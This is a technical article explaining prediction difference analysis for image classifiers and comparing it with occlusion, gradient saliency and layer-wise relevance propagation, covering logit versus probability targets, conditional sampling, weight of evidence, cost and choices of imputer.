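# Prediction difference analysis compared with gradient, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation maps for image classifiers

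## What a relevance map is and what it can claim

Prediction difference analysis (PDA) explains a single decision of an image classifier. An analyst replaces one small part of the image with other plausible content, runs the classifier again and records how much the prediction changes, then repeats this across the whole image. The result is a relevance map, an array that gives each pixel or region of the image a score for its part in that prediction. Researchers also call these arrays saliency maps, heatmaps or attribution maps. They often compare PDA with three other methods: occlusion, which covers regions with a fixed filler such as a grey square; gradient saliency, which uses derivatives; and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the classifier's output back through the network towards the pixels.

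Maps from different methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of this disagreement is error, but the methods also measure different quantities. One of these differences, the choice of which classifier output to explain, has little to do with the method.

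### Logits and probabilities

A classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical network of that period, which takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers, and passes it through eight layers. The second layer responds to corners and edges, the fourth to features such as dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects. The last layer produces one number for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Later designs changed the layers in between but still produce one number per class.

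These final numbers are the logits. A logit can take any value, positive or negative, and a higher one means more evidence for its class. The softmax function turns the whole set into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{i} e^{z_i}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. The exponentials make every term positive. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1 and makes each probability depend on every logit.

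A hypothetical three-class classifier, given a photograph of a hot-air balloon, illustrates how this affects a map. Covering the basket does not change the balloon logit but raises the parachute logit by 2, while covering the sky lowers all three logits by 2.

| | Balloon logit | Parachute logit | Umbrella logit | Balloon probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 5 | 3 | 0 | 87.6% |
| Basket covered | 5 | 5 | 0 | 49.8% |
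| Sky covered | 3 | 1 | −2 | 87.6% |

With the same method, picture and network, a map of the balloon logit gives the sky a score of 2 and the basket 0, while a map of the balloon probability gives the sky 0 and the basket almost 38 percentage points.

Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, as Lerma and Lucas (2023) show in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, and this explains the sky example. Two networks could therefore agree on every probability in the neighbourhood of an image and still have very different logit gradients, and so very different maps. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, extend this to maps whose entries sum exactly to the logit. Adding any one pattern to the maps of all the classes leaves the prediction unchanged.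 They cancel this common pattern by subtracting one class's map from another's.

The case for logits is older. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images that maximise a class's score. They used logits because a probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall, and they got less striking images when they tried probabilities. Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities on balance but concede that the gradient of a probability tends to vanish when the output is close to its limit, which leaves some gradient methods with little signal.

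A reader might see the choice as one between two questions, which Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) phrase in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* as "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?"

*(Correction: the opening of the last sentence is garbled. It should read: "The choice is between two questions, and Elisha, Cohen and colleagues give them names.")*

They add that the field has no consensus on what a map is for. A logit map comes closer to showing which features support a class, and a probability map to showing which features distinguish that class from the others. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) shows the difference with a photograph of an elephant, for which the network's top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The logit maps, made just before the softmax, looked alike because similar features identify every kind. The probability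 maps, made after it, differed, and the ears separated the winning subspecies from the other two. For Grad-CAM, a gradient method that draws its maps from a late layer of the network, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the probability map is a weighted sum of the differences between the target class's logit map and the logit map of each other class.

Tests have not settled whether it is better to explain the probability or the logit. In the tests in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), Grad-CAM-type methods tended to do better on probabilities, methods that integrate gradients along a path did better on logits, and plain gradient methods fluctuated. Zeiler and Fergus mapped a probability, Simonyan and colleagues mapped a logit, and PDA normally uses a quantity computed from the probability, so comparing their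 published maps mixes differences in output with differences in method.

### Pixels, patches and superpixels

Each score in a relevance map belongs to a unit of the image, the smallest of which is the pixel. A patch is a square block of neighbouring pixels, such as the 10-by-10 blocks that Zintgraf and colleagues chose for ImageNet, or the 32-by-32 blocks that *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) used for occlusion. A superpixel is a connected group of pixels with similar colour or brightness, which the analyst treats as one feature. It is more likely than a patch to stop at the edge of a dog's ear instead of including part of the wall behind it. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs around one image, starts by dividing the image into superpixels, as *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) describes.

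Scores may also have a sign. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) interpret a positive score as evidence for the class and a negative score as evidence against it. The sign means the same in PDA. In one of Zintgraf and colleagues' examples, a network correctly labels a cockatoo. The bird's face counts for the label and parts of its body count against it, probably because the network treats them as evidence for its second choice, a white wolf. Simonyan and colleagues discard the sign, so their maps show which pixels the score is sensitive to, but not whether those pixels favour the class.

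### Three operations on one photograph

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a pomeranian with a tennis ball and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. This approach, called removal, measures how much the prediction would change if a region were absent. Pixels can't be deleted from a classifier's input, so something has to replace them. Occlusion uses a fixed filler, while prediction difference analysis averages the classifier's predictions over many sampled replacements.

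Gradient maps are computed without removing any part of the image. The analyst takes the derivative of the "pomeranian" score with respect to every pixel value, which requires a single backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues describe the largest derivatives as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. The map therefore shows where a tiny change would affect the score, which is different from showing the effect of removing pixels. A prediction can depend entirely on a face even though slightly brightening any one pixel in it barely changes the score.

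Redistribution methods leave the photograph unchanged. LRP starts from the score that the network computed for "pomeranian" and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, roughly in proportion to what each contributed, and so on down to the pixels. Samek and colleagues compare this process to Kirchhoff's laws for electric circuits, since what flows into a neuron flows out again. The aim is to find how much of the actual score each pixel accounts for. Conserving the total does not guarantee a sensible answer, so the rule for dividing the score matters as much as conservation does. Bach and colleagues, for example, construct a redistribution that conserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the output, which they call unrealistic for many problems.

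The methods produce visibly different maps. Samek and colleagues compared occlusion, LRP and integrated gradients on five ImageNet photographs. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. Occlusion gave coarse regions, while integrated gradients gave fine speckle with many positive and negative scores. LRP kept the fine detail, but had fewer negative scores and tended to mark whole features. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a map is meaningful only relative to them. That seems right, but a map can still be wrong once the analyst has fixed the question it is meant to answer.

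### Faithfulness and plausibility

Zintgraf and colleagues also ran PDA on a photograph of a balloon, using three networks that were standard at the time. The map for AlexNet, the simplest of the three, put weight on the sky. For VGG, a deeper network, the basket mattered far more than anything else. VGG's second-highest prediction was "parachute", and the researchers presume that it had learned to distinguish balloons from parachutes by the square basket.

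The AlexNet map is meant to show what AlexNet's output depends on. If the output really does depend on the sky, the map is right to highlight it, although a viewer may well think the method has failed because the sky is not part of the balloon. Any fault would then lie in the classifier.

The standard terms come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. They wrote about language systems, but the distinction applies unchanged to images.

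Classifiers do rely on backgrounds, so an odd-looking map is worth taking seriously. Setpal and Liu trained a ResNet-50 network to separate waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which most birds appear in their natural habitat. Its accuracy was 98% on test images with the usual backgrounds, but fell to 41% when the backgrounds were switched, below the 50% expected from guessing. They also estimated that the background contributed 46% of the prediction score, but that figure comes from a relevance map and depends on the map's assumptions. The fall in accuracy is stronger evidence because it can be measured without a map.

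Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would not reflect how the model works. The same objection applies to scoring a map by its overlap with a hand-drawn outline of the object. A map for AlexNet that marked only the balloon would score well even if the network relied on the sky.

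*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful explanation for images as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. This is hard to check because, as Samek and colleagues point out, true explanations to compare against are generally impossible to collect, since an expert would first have to know how the network decides. The definition also leaves open whether "influence" means the effect of removal or of a tiny change. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will be faithful everywhere, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

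Even a faithful relevance map shows only where in the image the classifier's evidence lies. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, relevance methods help with triage and debugging but do not reveal how a network represents the pixels or uses them from layer to layer. A map also describes the classifier rather than the world, so highlighted sky in an image classified as a balloon is not evidence that sky makes something a balloon.

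### Line of descent

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published the original prediction difference analysis in 2008, for classifiers in general. According to Zintgraf and colleagues, the method estimates how a prediction would change if one feature were unknown, and can do so in three ways: by labeling the feature as unknown, retraining the classifier without it, or averaging the prediction over the values the feature might take.

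Two papers on convolutional networks appeared within weeks of each other at the end of 2013. Simonyan and colleagues introduced gradient saliency for these networks, crediting a similar technique from 2010. Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion with a sliding grey square and presented their paper at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2014. Bach and colleagues published LRP in July 2015. In 2017, Zintgraf and colleagues adapted the 2008 method to deep networks. They removed whole patches at a time and sampled replacement values that were likely given the neighbouring pixels. Later papers also call the method PredDiff.

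## Prediction difference analysis step by step

In Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's original method, a feature matters if the prediction changes when the feature is unknown. A feature might be a patient's age in a table of medical records or the colour of one pixel in a photograph.

Zintgraf and colleagues describe three ways to make a feature unknown: labelling it "unknown", retraining the classifier without it, and averaging over its possible values, which statisticians call marginalising the feature. They explain that only averaging suits deep image networks. Few classifiers accept the label "unknown", and retraining would require a new network for every pixel or patch. Each new network might also work differently from the one that made the prediction.

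### Averaging over possible values

Let $x_i$ be the feature, $x_{\setminus i}$ the rest of the image and $c$ the class. The prediction without the feature is then

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{x_i} p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}, x_i)$$

Each term is the classifier's output for one possible value of the feature, multiplied by the probability of that value given the rest of the image. The sum is the average of these outputs, weighted by those probabilities.

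The outputs are easy to get, since the analyst only has to run the classifier. The probabilities of the values are harder because they require a model of which images are likely. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko avoided the problem by treating each feature as independent of all the others:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}) \approx \sum_{x_i} p(x_i)\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}, x_i)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is how often each value occurs in the data. Marginal sampling draws replacements from this distribution without regard to the rest of the image, while conditional sampling draws values that are likely given the remaining pixels.

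The choice between conditional and marginal sampling can change a score a great deal. Suppose that a region can only be dark or light, and that in this image it is dark. Dark and light are equally common in the data, but with these surroundings the region has a 90% chance of being dark. The classifier gives the class a probability of 0.8 if the region is dark and 0.3 if it is light. Conditional sampling averages these to 0.75, so removing the region lowers the probability by 0.05. Marginal sampling averages them to 0.55, so removing it lowers the probability by 0.25, five times as much.

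Marginal sampling treats a pixel as independent of the pixels around it, which is a poor assumption for photographs. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016), an early version of the 2017 paper, gives the example of a red pixel, which is unlikely to appear suddenly in a clear blue sky.

### Filling a patch from its border

Zintgraf and colleagues could not model whole photographs, so they modeled small patches instead. A pixel depends most strongly on the pixels near it, and in much the same way everywhere in the image, so a single patch model can serve every position.

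They also removed patches instead of single pixels, because they expected a network to cope easily with the loss of one pixel. For a patch $x_w$ of $k \times k$ pixels, they took a larger patch $\hat{x}_w$ of $l \times l$ pixels around it and used the approximation

$$p(x_w \mid x_{\setminus w}) \approx p(x_w \mid \hat{x}_w \setminus x_w)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the border, the part of the larger patch outside the smaller one. With the usual settings of $k = 10$ and $l = 14$, the border is two pixels wide. In each colour channel, 96 border pixels determine what is likely for the 100 pixels inside.

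Zintgraf and colleagues modelled patches with a multivariate Gaussian. It has an average value for each pixel position in the patch and a covariance for each pair of positions, which measures how strongly the two pixels tend to vary together. In 2016 they estimated these numbers from about 25,000 ImageNet patches. Zintgraf's released code, *DeepVis PredDiff*, fits a separate Gaussian to each colour channel, by default from 20,000 patches.

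A Gaussian is convenient because the distribution of some pixels given others has an exact formula. Write 1 for the inner pixels and 2 for the border, with $\mu$ for averages and $\Sigma$ for blocks of covariances. The inner pixels then follow a Gaussian with

$$\mu_{1 \mid 2} = \mu_1 + \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}(x_2 - \mu_2), \qquad \Sigma_{1 \mid 2} = \Sigma_{11} - \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}\Sigma_{21}$$

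The mean is the average patch, shifted according to how the actual border $x_2$ differs from the average border, so a blue border produces a mostly blue filling. The covariance determines how much samples vary around that mean. The code then clips pixel values to the range found in the data.

The formula for the covariance does not include the border values $x_2$, so samples vary as much inside a clear sky as inside a hedge. This makes them too rough for the sky and too smooth for the hedge. A classifier may react to the false texture, which could explain some of the weight that AlexNet's map put on the sky around the balloon. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that this weight might be due to the network's simple architecture.

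A narrow border also leaves out most of the picture. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) criticises the local Gaussian for ignoring global context, since the same patch can mean different things in different surroundings. If the patch covers an ostrich's eye, for example, the two-pixel border may contain only skin and feathers, and the samples will resemble them. A model that used the rest of the head would often put an eye there. Zintgraf and colleagues expected more sophisticated generative models to give better results but need more computation, and later researchers have tried several.

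### The algorithm

The full procedure takes an image, a class, the two patch sizes and a number of samples $S$, which is usually ten.

1. Run the classifier on the unaltered image and record the probability of the class.
2. Place a $k \times k$ window in one corner of the image and find the $l \times l$ patch around it. At the edge of the image, the code shifts the larger patch so that it stays inside.
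3. Draw $S$ replacements for the window. Run the classifier on each altered copy of the image and average the $S$ probabilities.
4. Compare this average with the original probability, and add the resulting score to a running total for every pixel in the window.
5. Move the window by one pixel and repeat steps 2 to 4 until it has occupied every position.
6. Divide each pixel's total by the number of windows that contained it.

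The score in step 4 is the weight of evidence, which Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had proposed as one way to compare the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{WE}_w(c \mid x) = \log_2 \mathrm{odds}(c \mid x) - \log_2 \mathrm{odds}(c \mid x_{\setminus w}), \qquad \mathrm{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Scores are measured in bits. A score of 1 means removing the patch halves the odds of the class, and a score of −1 means removing it doubles them.

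Because the windows overlap, a pixel's final score is the average effect of removing each window that contains it, not the effect of removing that pixel alone. With $k = 10$, most pixels lie in 100 windows, and two pixels side by side share 90 of them. The map will therefore look smooth whatever the classifier does, so its smoothness is not evidence of accuracy.

### One patch worked through

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "ostrich". The analyst draws ten replacements for one patch, and the classifier's outputs are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.6.

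Without the patch, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, a difference of 0.3. The log ratio, $\log_2(0.9/0.6)$, is 0.585 bits. The odds fall from 0.9/0.1 = 9 to 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, a factor of 6, so the weight of evidence is $\log_2 6$, or 2.585 bits.

The next table applies the same three measures to other patches in this photograph, with different averages.

| Average probability without the patch | Probability difference | Log ratio (bits) | Weight of evidence (bits) |
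|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.078 | −1.078 |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.082 | 0.667 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.585 | 2.585 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 3.170 | 6.340 |

All three measures rank the patches in the same order. This is always true within one image because every patch starts from the same original probability, although averaging over overlapping windows can then change the order of the pixels. The measures differ in how strongly they show evidence against the class. A probability can't rise above 1, so the log ratio for this photograph can't go below −0.152. Evidence against a confident prediction would therefore hardly show on a log-ratio map, but it is clearly visible with the weight of evidence.

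One argument for the log ratio, however, comes from *PredDiff* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2021), which extended PDA to measure how much two regions depend on each other in their effect on a prediction. The paper requires this interaction to be zero when the regions are independent within each class. The log ratio can meet this requirement, provided that the sampler fills the two regions independently, but differences in probability and in log-odds do not. This property matters less to someone who only wants a map of single patches.

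Ten samples give a rough estimate. In the worked example, the outputs range from 0.1 to 0.9, and the standard error of their average is about 0.09. Shifting the average by one standard error in either direction gives a weight of evidence between 2.0 and 3.1 bits. Zintgraf and colleagues used ten samples because they observed no significant difference with more. Averaging over overlapping windows also removes some of the noise. Blücher and colleagues used 600 samples per patch on handwritten digits. They also point out that an analyst can resample the recorded outputs to put a confidence interval on each score, which the 2017 algorithm does not do.

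### The Laplace correction

The log-odds are infinite when a probability is exactly 0 or 1, and a computer will sometimes round a confident output to one of these values. The method therefore adjusts each probability before taking the logarithm:

$$p \leftarrow \frac{pN + 1}{N + K}$$

$N$ is the number of training images and $K$ is the number of classes. The effect is the same as adding one imaginary training example of each class, which pulls every probability slightly towards $1/K$.

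For ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, the correction turns a probability of 1 into 0.9992 and limits the log-odds to between about −20.3 and 10.3 bits. It mainly affects very confident predictions. For example, a fall from 0.9999 to 0.999 has a weight of evidence of 3.3 bits without the correction and 1.0 bits with it. Scores for an image that the network classifies with near certainty therefore depend partly on the size of the training set.

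### Cost

A 10 by 10 pixel window has 215 possible positions along each side of a 224 by 224 pixel image, or 46,225 positions in all. With ten samples at each position, one map requires 462,250 runs of the classifier, compared with a single backward pass for a gradient map.

In 2017, Zintgraf and colleagues reported that the method took an average of 20 minutes per image for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG on a graphics processor, or nearly 400 runs a second for AlexNet and about 110 for VGG. The 2016 version used 20 samples and took half an hour for AlexNet, one hour for GoogLeNet and five hours for VGG. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* lists slowness among the method's main faults and describes a variant that is up to ten times faster.

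Most of the computation comes from moving the window one pixel at a time. Shrinking the window to a single pixel would raise the number of positions only to 50,176. The released code also allows windows to be placed side by side without overlap. This would cut the number of positions to 484 and the number of runs to 4,840, about 1% of the full number, but the map would then be a mosaic of 10-by-10 blocks.

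The number of runs is the number of regions multiplied by the number of samples, so it grows linearly with each. Blücher and colleagues contrast this with exact Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. The number of runs this requires grows exponentially with the number of features. PDA considers only the case in which the feature is added last. This saves a lot of computation but works poorly when two regions carry the same evidence.

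### What a high score means

With conditional sampling, a patch gets a high score only if it is both useful for predicting the class and hard to predict from its neighbours. Zintgraf and colleagues regard pixels that are easy to predict as redundant and want them to have less weight in the map.

A simple classifier makes both requirements visible. In logistic regression, the natural logarithm of the odds is a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixel values, with a coefficient $\beta_i$ for each pixel. If the analyst averaged log-odds over the samples instead of probabilities, the weight of evidence of a patch would be exactly

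$$\frac{1}{\ln 2} \sum_{i \in w} \beta_i \,\bigl(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i \mid \text{border}]\bigr)$$

The last term is the pixel's expected value under the sampler, given the border. Because PDA averages probabilities, the formula is an approximation, which is good when the replacements change the prediction only slightly. Each pixel contributes its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its actual and expected values. A pixel therefore adds nothing to the score if the classifier doesn't use it, which makes the coefficient zero, or if its value matches the one expected from its neighbours, which makes the difference zero.

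A low score is therefore ambiguous. If the border completely determines a patch, a perfect sampler would reproduce that patch in every sample, and the patch would score zero however large its coefficients. That score is reasonable as a measure of what information the patch adds to the rest of the image, but it would mislead an analyst who wants to know which pixels the network uses.

The sign is easier to interpret, since it shows whether the classifier's confidence falls or rises without the patch. In their 2016 tests, Zintgraf and colleagues found that GoogLeNet treated a tabby cat's ear as strong evidence for "tabby cat" but large parts of its face as evidence against. They suggest that the face looked more like that of another kind of cat. The sign for the same feature can also differ between networks, as with a penguin's head that counted for the class in VGG and against it in AlexNet.

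The balance of positive and negative areas does not determine the label. A workshop version of *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) includes a photograph of a golf ball that AlexNet classified correctly with very high certainty, although large parts of the map were negative. Two small, strongly positive spots lay on the ball, and the researchers guess that its dimpled surface outweighed the evidence for "rugby ball". According to Blücher and colleagues, PDA scores add up to the prediction only in special cases, such as a linear model with independent features. They see the lack of this constraint as an advantage, because a method that forces the scores to add up has to divide the joint effects of several regions among individual regions.

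### Premises of the probabilistic reading

The marginalisation formula is a law of probability. Its result is the probability that a well-informed observer would give the class without having seen the patch, provided that the classifier's outputs are real probabilities and the sampler draws from the true distribution of replacements.

Blücher and colleagues stress that the formula is valid only for a well-calibrated classifier. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the images to which it gives a probability of 0.8 belong to the class. The softmax function does not ensure this, so they use temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number before the softmax. They choose the number to make confidence match accuracy, and it never changes which class gets the highest probability.

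Calibrating the network changes the map. In the hypothetical balloon classifier described earlier, covering the basket lowered the balloon's probability from 87.6% to 49.8%, a weight of evidence of 2.8 bits. If calibration divides the logits by 2, the probabilities become 69.0% and 48.0%, and the weight of evidence falls to 1.3 bits. Two analysts with the same network could therefore report scores that differ by about a factor of two if only one had calibrated it. The algorithm of Zintgraf and colleagues has no calibration step, and they ran it on publicly available networks.

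Any imputer, the sampler that fills in the removed pixels, only approximates the true distribution. A poor one gives too much weight to unlikely replacements. It can also create out-of-distribution inputs, which are images unlike those in the training data, and the classifier's output may be unreliable on them. Blücher and colleagues make this objection to marginal sampling in particular. Conditional sampling raises the same concern to a lesser degree, because the Gaussian produces false texture.

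When the premises fail, the score measures only how far this classifier's output moves, on average, when this sampler replaces the patch. The score then depends on both the classifier and the sampler, and separating their effects takes further tests, such as repeating the map with a different sampler.

### The experiments of 2016 and 2017

Zintgraf and colleagues tested the method on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, all now of historical interest. Their evidence is the appearance of the maps, and they chose the images in the main text from a small set to show a range of behaviour. They did not measure the maps' faithfulness, either by removing the highest-ranked regions to check that the prediction fell faster than with another method's ranking, or by using a classifier whose reasoning they already knew.

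"Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions: Prediction Difference Analysis" supports its case for conditional sampling by comparing the resulting maps with those from marginal sampling. In its experiments, marginal sampling filled each patch with the pixels at the same position in other photographs. On GoogLeNet's correct predictions of an ostrich and a saxophone, the marginal maps gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, most visibly in the saxophone picture. The conditional maps gave such pixels lower scores, as expected from the mathematics, and were more concentrated around the object. This concentration makes the maps more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful.

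They also varied the size of the window on AlexNet, keeping the border two pixels wide. To their surprise, removing even a single pixel measurably changed the prediction, but the signs in the single-pixel maps were hard to interpret. Very large windows gave blurred maps. They chose 10 by 10 pixels as a compromise between sharpness and a smooth appearance, which is a judgement about how the maps look. The choice matters because the maps for large windows were not simply smoothed copies of those for small ones. Removing a group of pixels together can have an effect that removing each of them alone does not.

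Single-pixel windows also gave the clearest contrast with gradient saliency. In 2016, Zintgraf and colleagues marked the top 5% of pixels according to each method, using AlexNet's logits. The gradient maps mostly marked the object, while PDA marked its outline. The sampler may explain part of this difference, because pixels on an edge are harder to predict from their neighbours than pixels inside a smooth surface. An outline would therefore tend to stand out even if the classifier used edge and surface pixels equally.

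Logits are not probabilities and have no odds, so logit maps need a different score. Zintgraf and colleagues used the activation difference, which is a unit's value on the original image minus its average value over the samples. They made the logit maps of the elephants this way, and the score also works for any unit inside the network. In a middle layer of GoogLeNet, they found one group of units that responded mostly to the eyes of animals and another that responded mostly to backgrounds.

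An appendix to the 2017 paper contains maps for 34 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, each beside a gradient map for the same class. These maps are better evidence than the selected examples because a reader can look for failures. Every map explains the correct class, even where the network preferred another. For a picture of a scuba diver, the PDA map has large negative areas; according to the caption, the diver looks more like a teapot to the classifier. The gradient maps omit the sign of the derivative, which shows only whether the score would rise or fall if the pixel became slightly brighter. The appendix does not compare the two methods numerically, so readers can compare the maps only by eye.

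The last experiment used three-dimensional brain scans of 100 patients with HIV and 70 healthy people, processed to show a quantity sensitive to microscopic tissue damage. Zintgraf and colleagues took 70 scans from each group and trained a logistic regression on 12 slices of each scan. It classified 69.3% of the scans correctly in cross-validation, where guessing would give 50%. Computing one map took about half an hour on an ordinary processor, with windows of 3 by 3 by 3 voxels (three-dimensional pixels). Making the sampler depend on position in the brain as well as on the neighbouring voxels made the maps slightly easier to interpret, because brain scans, unlike photographs, are all aligned the same way.

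Zintgraf and colleagues compared these maps with plots of the regression coefficients, which are common in neuroscience. The coefficients looked noisier and were the same for every patient, while the PDA maps were smoother and specific to each scan. That specificity is an advantage, because a coefficient alone does not show whether a given patient's tissue is unusual at that point. The smoothness is weaker evidence for PDA, since each voxel's score is an average over up to 27 overlapping windows. The formula of a logistic regression shows directly how it uses each voxel, so they could have checked PDA against a known answer, but the comparison was again visual. They presented the scans as a demonstration and claimed no medical validity for them. They added that clinical use would require a much better classifier, because the closer a classifier comes to the truth, the more its maps can reveal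 about the disease.

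## Occlusion and the choice of what replaces the removed pixels

Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion to test whether a network identifies an object from the object itself or from its surroundings. Besides the pomeranian, they tried their grey square on two other pictures. In a photograph of a car, the output was most sensitive to a wheel, although the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to lettering on the car. In a picture of faces and a dog, the strongest feature responded to the faces, but the output depended on the dog. So a map of what activates one part of a network can differ from a map of what the network's decision depends on.

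Subtracting the probability with the square in place from the original one gives the occlusion score of a region $w$:

$$p(c \mid x) - p(c \mid x_{\setminus w}, r)$$

Here $r$ is the filler. Prediction difference analysis has the same first term, but its second term is an average over many sampled replacements. If the sampler produced the same grey square every time, the average would equal the classifier's output for that square, and the two methods would agree. Sarpong and Commey describe a fixed reference as the deterministic limit of averaging over replacements. PDA usually converts the probabilities to log-odds and averages over overlapping windows, but both steps can also be used with a grey square. Occlusion runs the classifier once per position, while PDA usually runs it ten times.

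In the logistic regression discussed earlier, a pixel's contribution under PDA was its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its actual value and the value expected from its neighbours. Occlusion uses the filler's fixed value instead of the expected value. A pixel that already matches the grey filler therefore scores zero however much the classifier relies on it, and a bright pixel can score highly even if its value is fully predictable from its neighbours.

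### Three choices in every removal method

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show that 26 explanation methods combine three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to examine, and how to summarise the changes. The choices are independent, so an analyst can change one and keep the others. The table applies their scheme to five methods for images. RISE covers random parts of an image many times, and SHAP estimates Shapley values.

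| Method | Removal | Behaviour watched | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set pixels to zero | Prediction | Remove one region at a time |
| PDA | Average over conditional samples | Prediction | Remove one region at a time |
| LIME | Fixed default colour | Prediction | Fit an additive model to many removals |
| RISE | Set pixels to zero | Prediction | Average the output whenever a region is present |
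| SHAP | Average over conditional or marginal samples | Prediction | Shapley value |

Occlusion and PDA differ only in how they remove pixels. Setting pixels to zero usually turns them grey, because networks commonly receive images with the average colour already subtracted.

Covert and colleagues also give a test of whether a method removes a feature. If two images differ only inside a region, the classifier's output should be the same for both once that region is removed. A grey square passes this test, and so does a sampler that uses only the surrounding pixels. Blurring fails because the blurred region still depends on the original pixels. They also argue that averaging over the conditional distribution is the only kind of removal consistent with the axioms of probability. This argument supports PDA's goal but doesn't favor any particular sampler.

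### Imputers from flat colour to generated content

Replacing the removed pixels with a constant colour adds a flat shape whose sharp edges were not in the scene, and the classifier can treat those edges as evidence. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured this effect by sliding a 53-by-53 square over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When the square lay entirely outside the box around the object, a grey filler changed the probability of the correct class by 0.09 on average, and a generated filler changed it by 0.04. Part of the gap may be due to background information that the generator restored. Even so, the grey square often produced a large blob of high scores around the object, where there was little for the classifier to use.

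**Blurring** avoids the hard edges but leaves colours and rough shapes in place. It does little to remove something large and smooth, such as a mountain. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs, the classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 by chance. A region may therefore score low only because blurring did not remove the evidence in it.

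**Patches from other images** contain natural texture, but it does not match the surroundings. Each patch creates a seam around its edge and may contain part of another object. For example, a dog's eye pasted into the sky adds evidence for "dog" that the original photograph did not contain. Averaging over many patches reduces the effect of any single patch but does not remove the seams.

Colours drawn from the same image fit the scene better. In *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks*, Seo, Oh and Oh (2018) based a version of PDA on the assumption that the edges of a photograph mostly show background. They averaged the colour of each superpixel along the edge, found the largest cluster of similar colours, and filled each removed superpixel with random values close to that cluster's centre. In a photograph of two dogs, erasing the Samoyed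 cut the probability of "Samoyed" from 70.63% to 0.01%, while erasing the other dog or the grass had little effect. The method needs 62 runs of the classifier and took about five seconds per image, roughly a hundredth of the time needed by the original patch method. However, the filler has almost no texture and superpixels follow the object's outline, so an erased dog leaves a silhouette in the background colour, and a classifier that uses outlines may still respond to it.

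The local Gaussian described earlier matches the colours at the patch's border but gives every patch the same roughness. Classical inpainting fills the gap from its surroundings by a fixed rule, such as extending neighbouring pixel values or averaging nearby pixels. The result joins smoothly at the edges but is smeared inside. A smear is unusual in fur or grass, and it could resemble water or an out-of-focus background.

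**Generative inpainting** fills gaps using a network trained on many photographs. The classifier receives something close to an ordinary photograph, but false evidence can now come from whatever the generator invents, and this risk grows when most of the image is missing. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird in 50 photographs and had an inpainter called DeepFill supply the background, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), which uses inpainting to test maps rather than make them, replaces at most half the image because beyond that the generator often adds another object.

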